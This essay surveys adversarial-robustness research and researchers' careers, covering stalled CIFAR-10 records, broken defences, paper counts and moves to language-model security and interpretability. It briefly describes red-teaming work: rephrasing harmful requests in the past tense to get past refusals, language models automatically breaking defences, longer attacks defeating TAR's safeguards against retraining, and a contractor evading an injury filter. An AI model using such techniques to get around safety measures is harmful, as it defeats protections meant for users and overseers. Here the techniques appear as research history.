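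Researchers knew from the beginning that norm-bounded changes were a simplification. Rando and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. On this view, the field studied such changes because they were hard enough to drive progress and because broader robustness requires resisting them. The newer problems may seem harder only because researchers have moved from a simplified task to real security. This is a good answer to the criticism that the old problem was artificial, but it does less to excuse slow progress, because a simplified problem ought to be easier to solve. Rando and colleagues argue that without progress on carefully defined problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones.

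The reply that testing became reliable has more merit. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks in earlier robustness research as "generally reliable" and its datasets and test frameworks as standardised. Much of this is due to AutoAttack and RobustBench, although neither settles every case. Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of the 13 defences in the 2020 study, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also does not work directly on defences that try to detect and reject altered images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can be enough, because someone can always build a weak defence that blocks it.

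SABRE also shows that a good test can be misused. SABRE's inventors ran AutoAttack four years after its release, but treated this minimum test as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks. By 2024, researchers knew how to test an image classifier well, but conferences did not always require it.

Another reply is that newer AI systems are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but say that weak tests make it difficult to confirm. They think average performance has probably improved and the worst case has barely changed. If a system resists 99 attempts out of 100, most users will never see it fail, but an attacker can keep trying. Schwinn and colleagues are a little more hopeful about defences. Separate classifiers that check a language model's input and output text have had strong results in tests. This defence wasn't available for image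 classifiers, because their only output was a label.

### One complaint or two?

The complaint that defences failed is separate from the complaint that records slowed. The CIFAR-10 records came from adversarial training, so they would look much the same if the broken defences had never appeared. Adversarial training survived the 2018 study, and Tramèr and colleagues used it as a standard of comparison in 2020. Stricter testing can't explain the slowdown either, because RobustBench tested old and new networks with the same attack.

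The complaints also have different remedies. Better reviewing could have kept SABRE out of a leading conference, but it would not have raised the best robust accuracy. The diagnosis by Schwinn and colleagues fits the failed defences well, but it is less convincing for the record-setting ones, which had already passed a standard test. The scaling studies suggest that the need for more data and computing held those back.

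The two problems are probably connected, because inventing and then breaking flawed defences took time away from improving adversarial training. How much this slowed progress on the records is unknown. The problems also made each other look worse, because large reported gains on CIFAR-10 were likely to be wrong and the gains that held up were mostly small.

In his talk, Carlini presented the broken defence as an example of poor work and the records as the best the field had done. But he ended by warning the audience that if they repeated his field's mistakes, they would have "nothing to show for it" in ten years. That was too harsh on robustness research, and harsher than his own 2022 slides, in which he had credited it with better testing and certified robustness on ImageNet.

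## Did robustness researchers leave, and where did they go?

Some well-known robustness researchers moved to other subjects, but work in the field continued. The number of papers on adversarial examples grew faster in 2025 than in the years before 2024, and researchers posted roughly 2,800 such papers between September 2025 and September 2026. But many of the newer papers are about language models, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people still work on image classifiers.

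### What counts as leaving

A researcher who stops publishing on image classifiers may have done any of these things:

- **Changed the model.** The researcher still asks whether an attacker can make a model fail, but asks it of a newer kind of model. Bartoldson, who led the 2024 scaling study on CIFAR-10, was part of a 2025 team that attacked models taking both images and text.
- **Changed the problem.** The researcher works on another part of AI safety, such as whether a model deceives its developers.
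- **Left both.** The researcher works on something outside robustness and AI safety, such as proving that a computer chip has no bugs.

Researchers who changed only the model they study still use the same skills to work on the same question. Counting them as having left robustness research would exaggerate the departures, although they no longer help raise scores on CIFAR-10.

### Two groups of authors

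Hand-picked examples could make it look as if most researchers left or most stayed, so it is fairer to start from author lists fixed in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, had nine authors, and RobustBench had eight. Nobody was on both lists, so there are 17 people in all.

| Person | Earlier subject | Subject in 2025–2026 | Date of change | Kind of move |
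|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Breaking image defences | What language models can do to software security | Gradual, from about 2020 | Changed the model, then the problem |
| Athalye | Breaking image defences | Data and rewards for training language models | By 2021 | Left both |
| Papernot | Security and privacy of machine learning | Privacy, unlearning and auditing, with some work on attacks | No clear date | Broadened |
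| Andriushchenko, Flammarion | Testing image defences | Not traced (language-model papers in 2024) | Not traced | Not traced |
| Debenedetti | Testing image defences | Not traced (a 2025 paper on automated attacks) | Not traced | Not traced |
| Brendel, Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry, Rauber, Tsipras | Testing image defences | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Chiang, Croce, Hein, Mittal, Sehwag | Testing image defences | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |

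Fourteen of the 17 careers are untraced, and for those authors the earlier subject is that of the paper that puts them in the group. The groups therefore can't show how many people moved to interpretability, moved to the security of language models, or stayed. The three documented moves were quite different from one another, and none led to interpretability.

### Carlini: from image classifiers to language models

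Carlini began working on other kinds of attacks well before he changed employers. On his home page, he describes a 2020 attack that copied a neural network almost exactly by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. In 2021 he presented work that recovered hundreds of training examples from the language model GPT-2, some containing personal information. Later he and his co-authors showed that they could have tampered with a popular image dataset by buying expired domains it linked to.

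Carlini kept breaking image defences during these years, including SABRE. In March 2025 he moved from Google DeepMind to the AI company Anthropic, initially for a year. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was going there "to continue my research on adversarial machine learning". He had changed subject about five years before the move, without a clean break from his earlier work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti, Rando, Nasr and Tramèr, 2025, as listed in ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas*), a paper from the same month, combined his old and new subjects. It tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help, work that Carlini used to do by hand. Another of his 2025 papers showed that small changes to pictures cannot reliably stop image generators from imitating an artist's style.

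By 2026 Carlini had moved further from robustness research. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox 181 times, while an earlier model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

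This work uses a language model to attack software, whereas a robustness study would attack the model. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*, a profile on the site of a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his interests as control, model organisms, red-teaming, scheming and deception. Control means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model could do, and model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is the closest of these interests to what he did in 2019.

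### Athalye: hardware, data and noisy rewards

Athalye, who wrote the code for the rotated guacamole picture, left the field early. In 2021 he co-founded Cleanlab, a company that finds errors in datasets. In 2023 he was also a doctoral student at MIT working on hardware security modules, devices that protect secrets such as cryptographic keys. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, 2023) presented Knox, a framework for proving that such a device has no hardware bugs, software bugs or leaks through the time its operations take.

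This has something in common with certified robustness, since both replace testing with proof.

Handshake, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, bought Cleanlab in January 2026. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) wrote that the Cleanlab team would lead Handshake's AI research. At Handshake, Athalye co-wrote *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a study of what happens when a language model learns from a faulty grader.

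In that study, the model wrote short programs and earned a reward for each test they passed. The researchers sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts at the same problem. When they did this to 20% of groups, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct grading, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Part of the reason is that reversing the results for a whole group also reverses what the model learns from it. If this happens with probability p, the average learning signal, leaving aside some complications in the training method, is

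(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

of the original. At 20%, that leaves 60% of the signal, still pointing in the right direction. Random errors partly cancel out like this. An attacker's changes do not, because the attacker picks the worst one every time. The paper is about AI, but it is not about robustness in the sense that Athalye studied in 2018.

### Papernot and the RobustBench authors

"Left" would be the wrong word for Papernot, who already had a second subject to turn to. *Nicolas Papernot*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that has funded him since 2019, credits him and his collaborators with the first practical black-box attacks on deep networks, in which the attacker can't see inside the network. It also describes his work on differential privacy, which limits what a trained model reveals about any one person in its data.

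That second subject now seems to take up more of his time. The University of Toronto page *Nicolas Papernot* lists recent projects on private learning, machine unlearning, cryptographic auditing, proof that a model was trained as claimed, and the decline of generative models trained on their own output. None is about the robustness of image classifiers. In December 2024 he became co-director of Canada's AI safety research programme, according to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). Yet in August 2026 he, Yang and Lie posted a paper on attacks against systems that watch for changes in malicious software, a subject close to where research on adversarial examples began.

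Later papers also give some indication of what three of the RobustBench authors did next. *'adversarial examples' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes two 2024 papers on language models by Andriushchenko. One, written with Flammarion, tests whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them when they are rephrased in the past tense. The other tests how readily language-model agents carry out harmful tasks. Debenedetti worked on *AutoAdvExBench*. All three papers study the robustness of a newer kind of model or use such a model to study robustness, but a researcher may work on several subjects at once, and a few papers don't establish which is the main one.

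### What famous authors can and cannot show

Established researchers have more choice than students. Before joining Anthropic, Carlini also considered founding a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders, and applying for a university post. He acknowledged that it was a privilege to be able to leave a good job over how his employer handled publication, and that Anthropic had given him some special treatment. A doctoral student usually works on whatever the supervisor has money and expertise for, and may have to stay with a subject that has slowed until graduation.

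The bias could go in either direction. Famous researchers can leave more easily, but they have reputations, grants and students tied to robustness. Students have less to lose by choosing another subject at the start, and those who never enter robustness don't appear on any list of people who left it.

The two groups are also unusual because their best-known papers were about testing defences. People who worked on new kinds of adversarial training may have made different career choices. A better study would follow everyone who began a doctorate on robustness in, say, 2018, and compare them with those who began in 2023.

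### The number of papers kept growing

Paper counts include the students and newcomers that a list of famous authors leaves out. The longest-running count is Carlini's list of adversarial example papers on the preprint server arXiv. Carlini (2018), in a reading guide last updated in November 2019, put the count at more than 1,000. According to *New pages*, from Waseda University in Japan, the list stopped updating in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. A research group at the university has continued it since.

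| Date | Papers in total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | over 1,000 | Carlini's reading guide |
| 2021 | over 3,000 | Croce and colleagues |
| July 2024 | over 9,000 | Carlini's workshop talk |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list |
| September 2026 | about 16,500 | Carlini's list plus 2,806 papers from the continuation |

These totals give average rates, but not the number of papers for each calendar year. Assuming Carlini's talk referred to the same list, the list grew by roughly 1,700 papers a year between November 2019 and July 2024. Over the next 14 months it grew by between 3,200 and 4,000 a year, depending on how far above 9,000 the 2024 total was. So annual output about doubled in the period when the CIFAR-10 record stopped rising.

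The continuation has added about 2,900 papers a year. This is a lower rate than before, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Waseda group selects papers differently. The group trained a simple text classifier on the original list and keeps any new paper that scores at least 40%. On papers held back from training, the classifier almost perfectly separated those on Carlini's list from the rest. It may do less well on kinds of paper that hardly existed when he compiled the list. Output may have levelled off or dipped slightly since 2025, but it did not collapse. August 2026 had 226 papers, close to the monthly average of 244.

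*AutoAdvExBench* provides a second count, made for a different purpose. It started with 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and used a simple classifier to pick out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. It then used the language model GPT-4o to identify those about defences, which left 1,652. By this method, only about one in six of the 10,000 papers tries to solve the problem that RobustBench measures.

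The share was higher at the leading conferences and journals. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers on attacks and defences at six leading venues over three years. About 74% of those at machine-learning venues and 40% of those at computer-vision venues were about defences. The survey called the field "more active than ever" in the same year that the best score without added training images stopped rising.

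Growth varied across the field. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed attacks on models that use tables of data, such as records of network traffic. Publications on these attacks rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then began to level off. This is a small part of the field, but it shows that total publications can keep rising while growth in one subject slows.

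### What the newer papers are about

Waseda University's continuation gives some idea of how the subject has changed. In August 2026, 40 papers scored 90% or more, meaning they closely resemble the papers on Carlini's list. Judging by their titles, about nine of these concern language models or models that combine language with images or robot control, as do about half of the 37 papers that scored between 80% and 89%. Papers further down the list deal with jailbreaks, which get a language model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads.

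Even among the 40 most typical papers, few are about raising robust accuracy on standard photographs. Their subjects include malware, fraud detection, aerial images, text recognition and thermal cameras that detect people. Only three have adversarial training in their titles, and one of those is about linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

The entries on Gwern's reading list show the same shift, from mostly about image classifiers in 2018 to almost all about language models in 2026, though the list reflects one person's interests.

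The total therefore grew partly because the subject became broader. These figures can't rule out that research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shrank while the count of papers on adversarial examples doubled. Paper counts also don't measure the number of researchers, since each one may write more papers than before. And because machine learning as a whole has grown, a steady number of papers could be a falling share of the field.

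### Who still works on image classifiers

Several groups were still publishing on the original problem in 2026. In certified robustness, for example, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson built LipNeXt, and Brau, Piras and colleagues wrote the tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma set the latest ℓ∞ record for ordinary ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. These papers don't show whether all the groups' members have worked on robustness since 2019.

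Work on tested robustness also continued, some of it on a small scale. Pan (2026) wrote *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* alone at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. The paper is about fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using a one-step attack instead of the usual several-step one.

The method can suddenly stop producing robust networks. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the training loss didn't reveal the problem. Pan keeps a running average of the network's weights, which changes more slowly, and returns to it whenever robustness drops sharply on a separate set of images. This prevented the collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack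 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

That is 23 points below the record, but Pan was trying to reduce the computation needed for robust training. On CIFAR-100 the method slightly beat a standard multi-step method with about half the computation. A person working alone can still contribute to this sort of problem, but can no longer improve the overall record.

Others are looking for an alternative to adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from France, Abu Dhabi and Japan, describes a network whose units behave like oscillators that synchronize with one another. The team first trained it to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then to classify pictures, without ever showing it an attacked image. It reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ attack budget of 8/255.

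This is higher than the 73.71% record, but the two scores are not comparable. The oscillators start from random positions, and RobustBench excludes randomised networks. Habibi and colleagues present the leaderboard scores only as context. They used a version of AutoAttack made for randomised defences, which averages the gradient over 20 runs, and also checked for gradient masking with attacks that don't use the network's gradients.

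However, robust accuracy fell sharply when the team let each oscillator move in four dimensions instead of two, although clean accuracy rose. Earlier randomised defences also did well until someone designed an attack specifically for them. If the score survives such an attack, it would be the largest advance on CIFAR-10 since 2024, made by a team with no one from either group of well-known authors.

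## Was slow progress the reason they moved?

Slow progress was probably one reason among several. The few researchers who have publicly explained their moves more often mention language models, doubts about whether small pixel changes matter, or trouble with an employer. The timing also makes it less likely that stalled records drove people away, because the best scores on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet jumped in February 2023, just when many researchers were turning to language models.

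### Four explanations

Each of the likely explanations predicts something different about when people moved and where they went.

| Explanation | When people should have moved | Where they should have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | After the records slowed, above all in 2021 and 2022 on CIFAR-10 | Any subject with faster progress |
| Capable language models | Mostly after late 2022 | Language models, whatever they had studied before |
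| Doubt that small pixel changes matter | From about 2018 | More realistic attacks |
| Ordinary career changes | At graduations and job changes, in no particular period | No common destination |

Researchers may have left robustness because of diminishing returns and doubt, or because language models attracted them. Both reasons could have contributed, since someone who is no longer getting results needs less persuading to try a new subject.

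"Diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. It can mean that record results across the field are improving more slowly, or that one researcher's own ideas have stopped working. At least one researcher had a terrible few years while the field did well.

### The doubt about small pixel changes

The main statement of this doubt, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), came out in July 2018, when the CIFAR-10 record was still rising quickly. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small budget. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to obey these limits.

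They sorted attackers by what limits them:

- **The change must be undetectable.** Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case.
- **The content must survive.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, because the viewers don't mind.
- **The input must not look suspicious.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that a security guard would take for an ordinary face.
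- **The input must do a job.** A spam email has to deliver its advertisement and malware has to run, but the attacker can write either from scratch.
- **Nothing limits the input.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

The standard rule is closest to the undetectable change, the only kind on the list without a real example. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

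"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the network misclassifies the image. Adversarial training makes this attack more likely to succeed because it lowers accuracy on unmodified images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attackers turn up. Let q be the share of images that someone has attacked, and suppose the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. The defended network keeps 45.8% accuracy on them, under twenty steps of PGD. The two networks are equally accurate overall when

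95.2 (1 − q) = 87.3 (1 − q) + 45.8 q

which gives a q of about 15%. If attackers alter fewer images than that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, where the threshold is 7.1%. Later progress did improve the trade on CIFAR-10. The same calculation for the 2024 record network, set against the best ordinary classifier, gives about 7%. That is still a lot of attacks for most uses.

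Robustness to small changes also did not carry over well to larger ones. The best defence for handwritten digits at the time had withstood many attacks that stayed within the size of change it was designed to resist. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, leaving the digit easy to read, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of the network.

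Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small budget as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and had hoped that a solution would extend to other problems. The best solutions involved training directly on the measure, and they did not seem to extend to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues therefore advised researchers to study a realistic attacker or give a reason other than security for studying small changes.

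Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that an ordinary test set doesn't represent real conditions either, since it assumes no attacker is ever present. For security, it matters more whether an error is easy to find and repeat than how many errors there are. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might prove useful for security later.

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed small pixel changes as only one of several ways to fool a classifier. Others included rotating or shifting the image and trying many inputs that seemed likely to fail.

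The total number of papers on adversarial examples kept growing after about 2018, and Goodfellow co-wrote the 2019 guide to testing defences. If these doubts had driven people away, research on the standard problem should have shrunk over that period.

Researchers may have kept working on the problem despite the criticism because it was convenient. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, an essay that cites the 2018 critique, attributes the popularity of such work partly to how fun and easy it is. One short equation defines the problem, and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about spam or malware. Gilmer and colleagues also thought that clear numerical rules had made it easy for others to write follow-up papers.

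But the doubt lasted. Long after 2018, an AI safety researcher recalled, with some sadness, whole rooms of research posters about small perturbations. Almost all of the posters included a claim that the work would help make AI safe or reliable, and the researcher thought almost all of those claims were wrong.

### A researcher who moved twice

In the 2026 essay *My Research Journey Part 1*, a researcher describes starting a doctorate on the robustness of image classifiers at Tsinghua University in 2017. People can classify adversarial examples correctly, so the researcher read neuroscience papers, talked to neuroscientists and tried networks modelled on human vision. None of the networks was very robust to strong attacks. The researcher "barely published any paper for over two years" and calls this period the lowest point of the journey.

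Those years fell between 2017 and 2020, when the CIFAR-10 record was rising faster than it has since. The gains came from adversarial training, which did little to help researchers working on other ideas. Those researchers had a reason to move, but it can't have been the slowdown in the records, which came later.

In 2020 the researcher moved to attacks on physical objects, having come to see attacks on digital images as "sort of a 'toy setting'" that did no direct harm in the real world. Gilmer and colleagues had raised much the same doubt two years earlier. Two of the resulting papers on physical attacks were each accepted for oral presentation at a leading conference.

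The researcher moved to language models after 2022, when starting a postdoctoral job at the University of California, Berkeley. The essay describes the safety of language models as "a more immediate and practical problem" and mentions that many researchers in related fields made the same change. This fits the explanation that language models drew researchers away from adversarial robustness. But the new job may also have contributed, since researchers often change subject when they move to a new university.

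The researcher can't have benefited much from getting away from broken defences, because they found that stronger attacks soon broke the defences proposed for language models too.

The essay looks back up to nine years, and people often remember their careers as more orderly than they were. It is still useful evidence because it gives separate reasons for different moves, including an unflattering one.

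### Carlini's reasons

When Carlini announced his 2025 move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, he attributed it to difficulty publishing at DeepMind rather than to slow progress in the field. He believed that research on the security of machine learning should be open by default, and wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years.

He gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic over his other options. Most importantly, he studied the security of large models, and working at a company that trains them would let him influence their design before release. He also thought that he was better at technical work than at advising others, and that a company job would be easier to leave if it went badly. He didn't mention slow progress on robustness, though a public statement about changing employers would be an unlikely place to mention it.

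Carlini said more about the subject itself in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview from early 2025, before he left DeepMind. He said that in the previous year he had worked on only two or three papers about breaking particular defences. He had spent most of his time on broader questions, such as how far real systems are open to attack and what models reveal about their training data. Breaking an image defence published at IEEE S&P had taken him an hour or two. He said of such work, "I'm not developing new science", and explained that he goes through a long list of faults he has seen before until he finds the one that fits.

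He also had little interest in attacking defences that build on adversarial training, because he believes most of them work roughly as reported. He might lower their scores by a couple of points, which he didn't think was worth much of his time. Breaking flawed defences had become routine, and there was little to find by attacking sound ones. This is a kind of diminishing returns, but faster progress on the leaderboard would not have changed it.

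The interview also explains why gains on the leaderboard may matter less to a security researcher than to someone in machine learning. Carlini called 70% robust accuracy a remarkable achievement compared with zero. But an attacker who can try several images needs only one to work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds against a network with robust accuracy p is

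1 − pⁿ

At 70% robust accuracy, an attacker with four tries succeeds 76% of the time. At 80%, which no CIFAR-10 network has reached at the usual perturbation budget, the attacker would still succeed 59% of the time with four tries and 89% with ten.

Carlini could also move to newer models easily because his experience still applied. His example was TAR, a method meant to stop people from retraining a downloadable language model to remove its safety measures. TAR trained the model against weak one-step attacks. Early adversarial training had failed because it did the same, so Carlini assumed that longer attacks would break TAR too, and they did.

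### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is an example of a whole group changing subject. It began an adversarial training project in mid-2021 and started working on interpretability within about six months. The project disappointed its own team, but only after the interpretability work had begun, so the disappointment did not cause the change.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that used text instead of images. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Attackers could write whatever they liked, so the team relied on people to judge whether a sentence described an injury.

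The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction, and then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to notice.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the team kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

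The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not measurably reduce ordinary failures. On unaltered text, the final classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, the same number as before the three rounds.

The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they "fell well short of that target" and that their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member had used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%.

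Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had mostly submitted examples of borderline injuries, so the classifier had seldom trained on blatant ones. He still called adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to the problem, and planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check. Filan (2022) had interviewed him about his group's work the month before, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

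By then, Redwood had been working on interpretability for months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around the middle of 2025, two of its researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recall that in late 2021 the organisation decided the adversarial project had gone "pretty well" and divided its research between adversarial training and interpretability. The adversarial project, which had at first occupied everyone, continued with four people.

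Shlegeris gave several reasons for adding interpretability, none of which was a complaint about robustness. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the subject that looked promising. He also thought interpretability would suit his strengths in mathematics and inventing concepts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Redwood often consulted, considered the plan reasonable and suggested some directions.

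These are memories from more than three years later, but they are unflattering to the people recalling them. Shlegeris now thinks the adversarial project went "surprisingly badly" and that judging it a success in 2021 was premature. Someone inventing a tidy explanation would more likely have said that Redwood saw the problems early and moved on.

Slow progress seems a more likely reason for Greenblatt's own change of subject. He had been working on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, a proposed way to train against failures without finding the exact inputs that cause them. He said it "didn't go anywhere", and Redwood moved him to interpretability. But Redwood had already chosen interpretability by then, so the theory's failure may only have determined who would work on it.

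Redwood did not conclude that robustness was hopeless, either. Shlegeris mainly regrets how the team worked. He wishes it had started with a roughly month-long project and published something sooner. Greenblatt wishes Redwood had built something like constitutional classifiers in 2022 or 2023. Anthropic later developed these filters to stop its language models from giving dangerous answers, and Shlegeris considers them very similar in some ways to what Redwood had tried. Redwood also became pessimistic about interpretability by the end of 2022 and later changed direction again.

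### Comparing the reasons with the dates

The table sets each move beside what was happening to the CIFAR-10 record.

| Move | Date | CIFAR-10 record at the time | Reason given | When the person gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua researcher, to physical attacks | 2020 | Rising | Own ideas had failed; digital attacks seemed a toy problem | Years later |
| Redwood, adding interpretability | Late 2021 | Flat since March | A promising subject that suited its researchers | Years later |
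| Tsinghua researcher, to language models | After 2022 | Up four points in February 2023 | A more immediate and practical problem | Years later |
| Carlini, away from breaking image defences | Gradual, clear by 2024 | Rising slowly | Little new science in it | At the time |
| Carlini, to Anthropic | March 2025 | No new record since 2024 | Publication rules; influence on large models | At the time |

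Only Redwood's change came during the long flat period between March 2021 and February 2023, and Redwood believed its own robustness work was going well. The researcher who most clearly described being pushed out had their worst years while the record was rising.

The gains of 2023 and 2024 also count against the simplest version of this explanation. If people had been leaving because the records were flat, the jump in early 2023 should have persuaded some to stay. The ImageNet record was rising even faster.

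This argument is weaker for researchers who lacked the computing power needed for the new CIFAR-10 records. A doctoral student comparing training methods on the original images would have seen the record barely improve throughout. Diminishing returns may have mattered most to such students, but none of the accounts comes from one.

The rise of language models explains the later moves better than slow progress does. It accounts for the Tsinghua researcher's second move and probably for the 2024 papers by two RobustBench authors. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can't explain every move, because Carlini had extracted training data from GPT-2 by 2021.

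Doubt about small pixel changes explains the 2020 move to physical attacks but few of the other moves. Ordinary career changes are harder to rule out, because they can accompany any of the other reasons. The Tsinghua researcher changed subject when starting a new job. Athalye had stopped working on image defences by 2021, the year he co-founded a company. That was before chatbots and the ImageNet gains of 2022 and 2023.

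### How to separate push from pull

The best period for testing whether slow progress drove researchers away is the 20 months between March 2021, when the CIFAR-10 record levelled off, and November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Progress was already slow then, and language models were less attractive to researchers than they later became, though GPT-3 already existed. Departures should have risen during those months if slow progress was driving people away, whereas most should have come afterwards if language models were the main cause.

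Comparisons with other researchers would help too. If slow progress drove people away, those working on CIFAR-10, where the record was flat, should have left before those working on ImageNet, where it rose quickly. The appeal of language models should have drawn both groups at about the same time, along with people from parts of computer vision where progress had not slowed. If people from those areas moved to language models as often as robustness researchers did, slow progress in robustness would explain very little.

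The accounts here come from people who chose to explain themselves in public. A survey could include those who didn't, such as students who left research altogether. Whoever runs it should ask about each researcher's own results separately from the field's, since the two differed sharply at Tsinghua. They should also ask what each person would have done if language models had arrived while robustness scores were still rising, and what they would have done if scores had slowed and nothing new had come along. Grant applications and emails from the time of each move would help check the answers, because even Redwood's researchers now judge their 2021 project very differently from how they judged it then.

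## What drew newcomers to interpretability?

Interpretability offered newcomers experiments that took days, long public lists of unanswered questions, and mentors looking for students. Getting started in robustness was almost as easy, but newcomers soon had to compete with the best published results or find a fault in someone else's defence. Interpretability attracted more of the people who came because of AI safety, though robustness still seems to have attracted more people overall.

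### A first project in interpretability

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His advice for beginners, dated September 2025, divides the first few months into three stages:

1. Spend at most a month on the basics, which include linear algebra, the standard techniques and building a small language model from scratch.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.
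3. Work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well.

One of his exercises shows how small an experiment can be. It uses GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The beginner asks a newer chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on all of them and records its activations, the numbers it calculates partway through. At a middle layer there are 768 of these for each word or piece of a word. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a steering vector:

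v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

The beginner then adds v to the activations at that layer while GPT-2 Small generates new text, and asks the chatbot to rate how happy the text sounds. If the ratings go up, v probably represents something related to happiness.

A careful beginner would also try a random vector of the same length. Nanda describes a published method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, which supposedly worked by adding a meaningful vector. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because any vector that large broke the model.

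Work like this needs little computing power. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that a free online notebook was enough to get started, although he tells people to rent a better chip later. He also said that beginners need only a few areas of mathematics, and have few concepts to learn before they can follow the field's latest papers. He wants beginners to make a new plot every few minutes where they can, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours.

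A beginner can get an interesting result in an afternoon, but it is harder to know whether the result is right, and the beginner may not learn that it was wrong until much later. Nanda once supervised a paper on how tiny networks perform a mathematical task called group composition, and the evidence seemed to support his initial explanation. A second paper found that this explanation had missed several important things, and a third, which he thinks he believes, found gaps in both.

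Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty at first, and suggests repeating a published experiment and then extending it. For example, researchers have found a single direction in some models' activations that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. A beginner can use the original data to look for the same direction in a newer model. Companies keep releasing models, so there is usually one that nobody has checked.

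### A first project in robustness

Someone with an idea for a new defence has more to do before learning whether it works:

1. Choose a dataset and a perturbation budget, usually CIFAR-10 and 8/255.
2. Train a network with ordinary adversarial training, for comparison.
3. Train a second network with the new idea added.
4. Run AutoAttack on both.
5. Design an adaptive attack against the new idea and try hard to break it.

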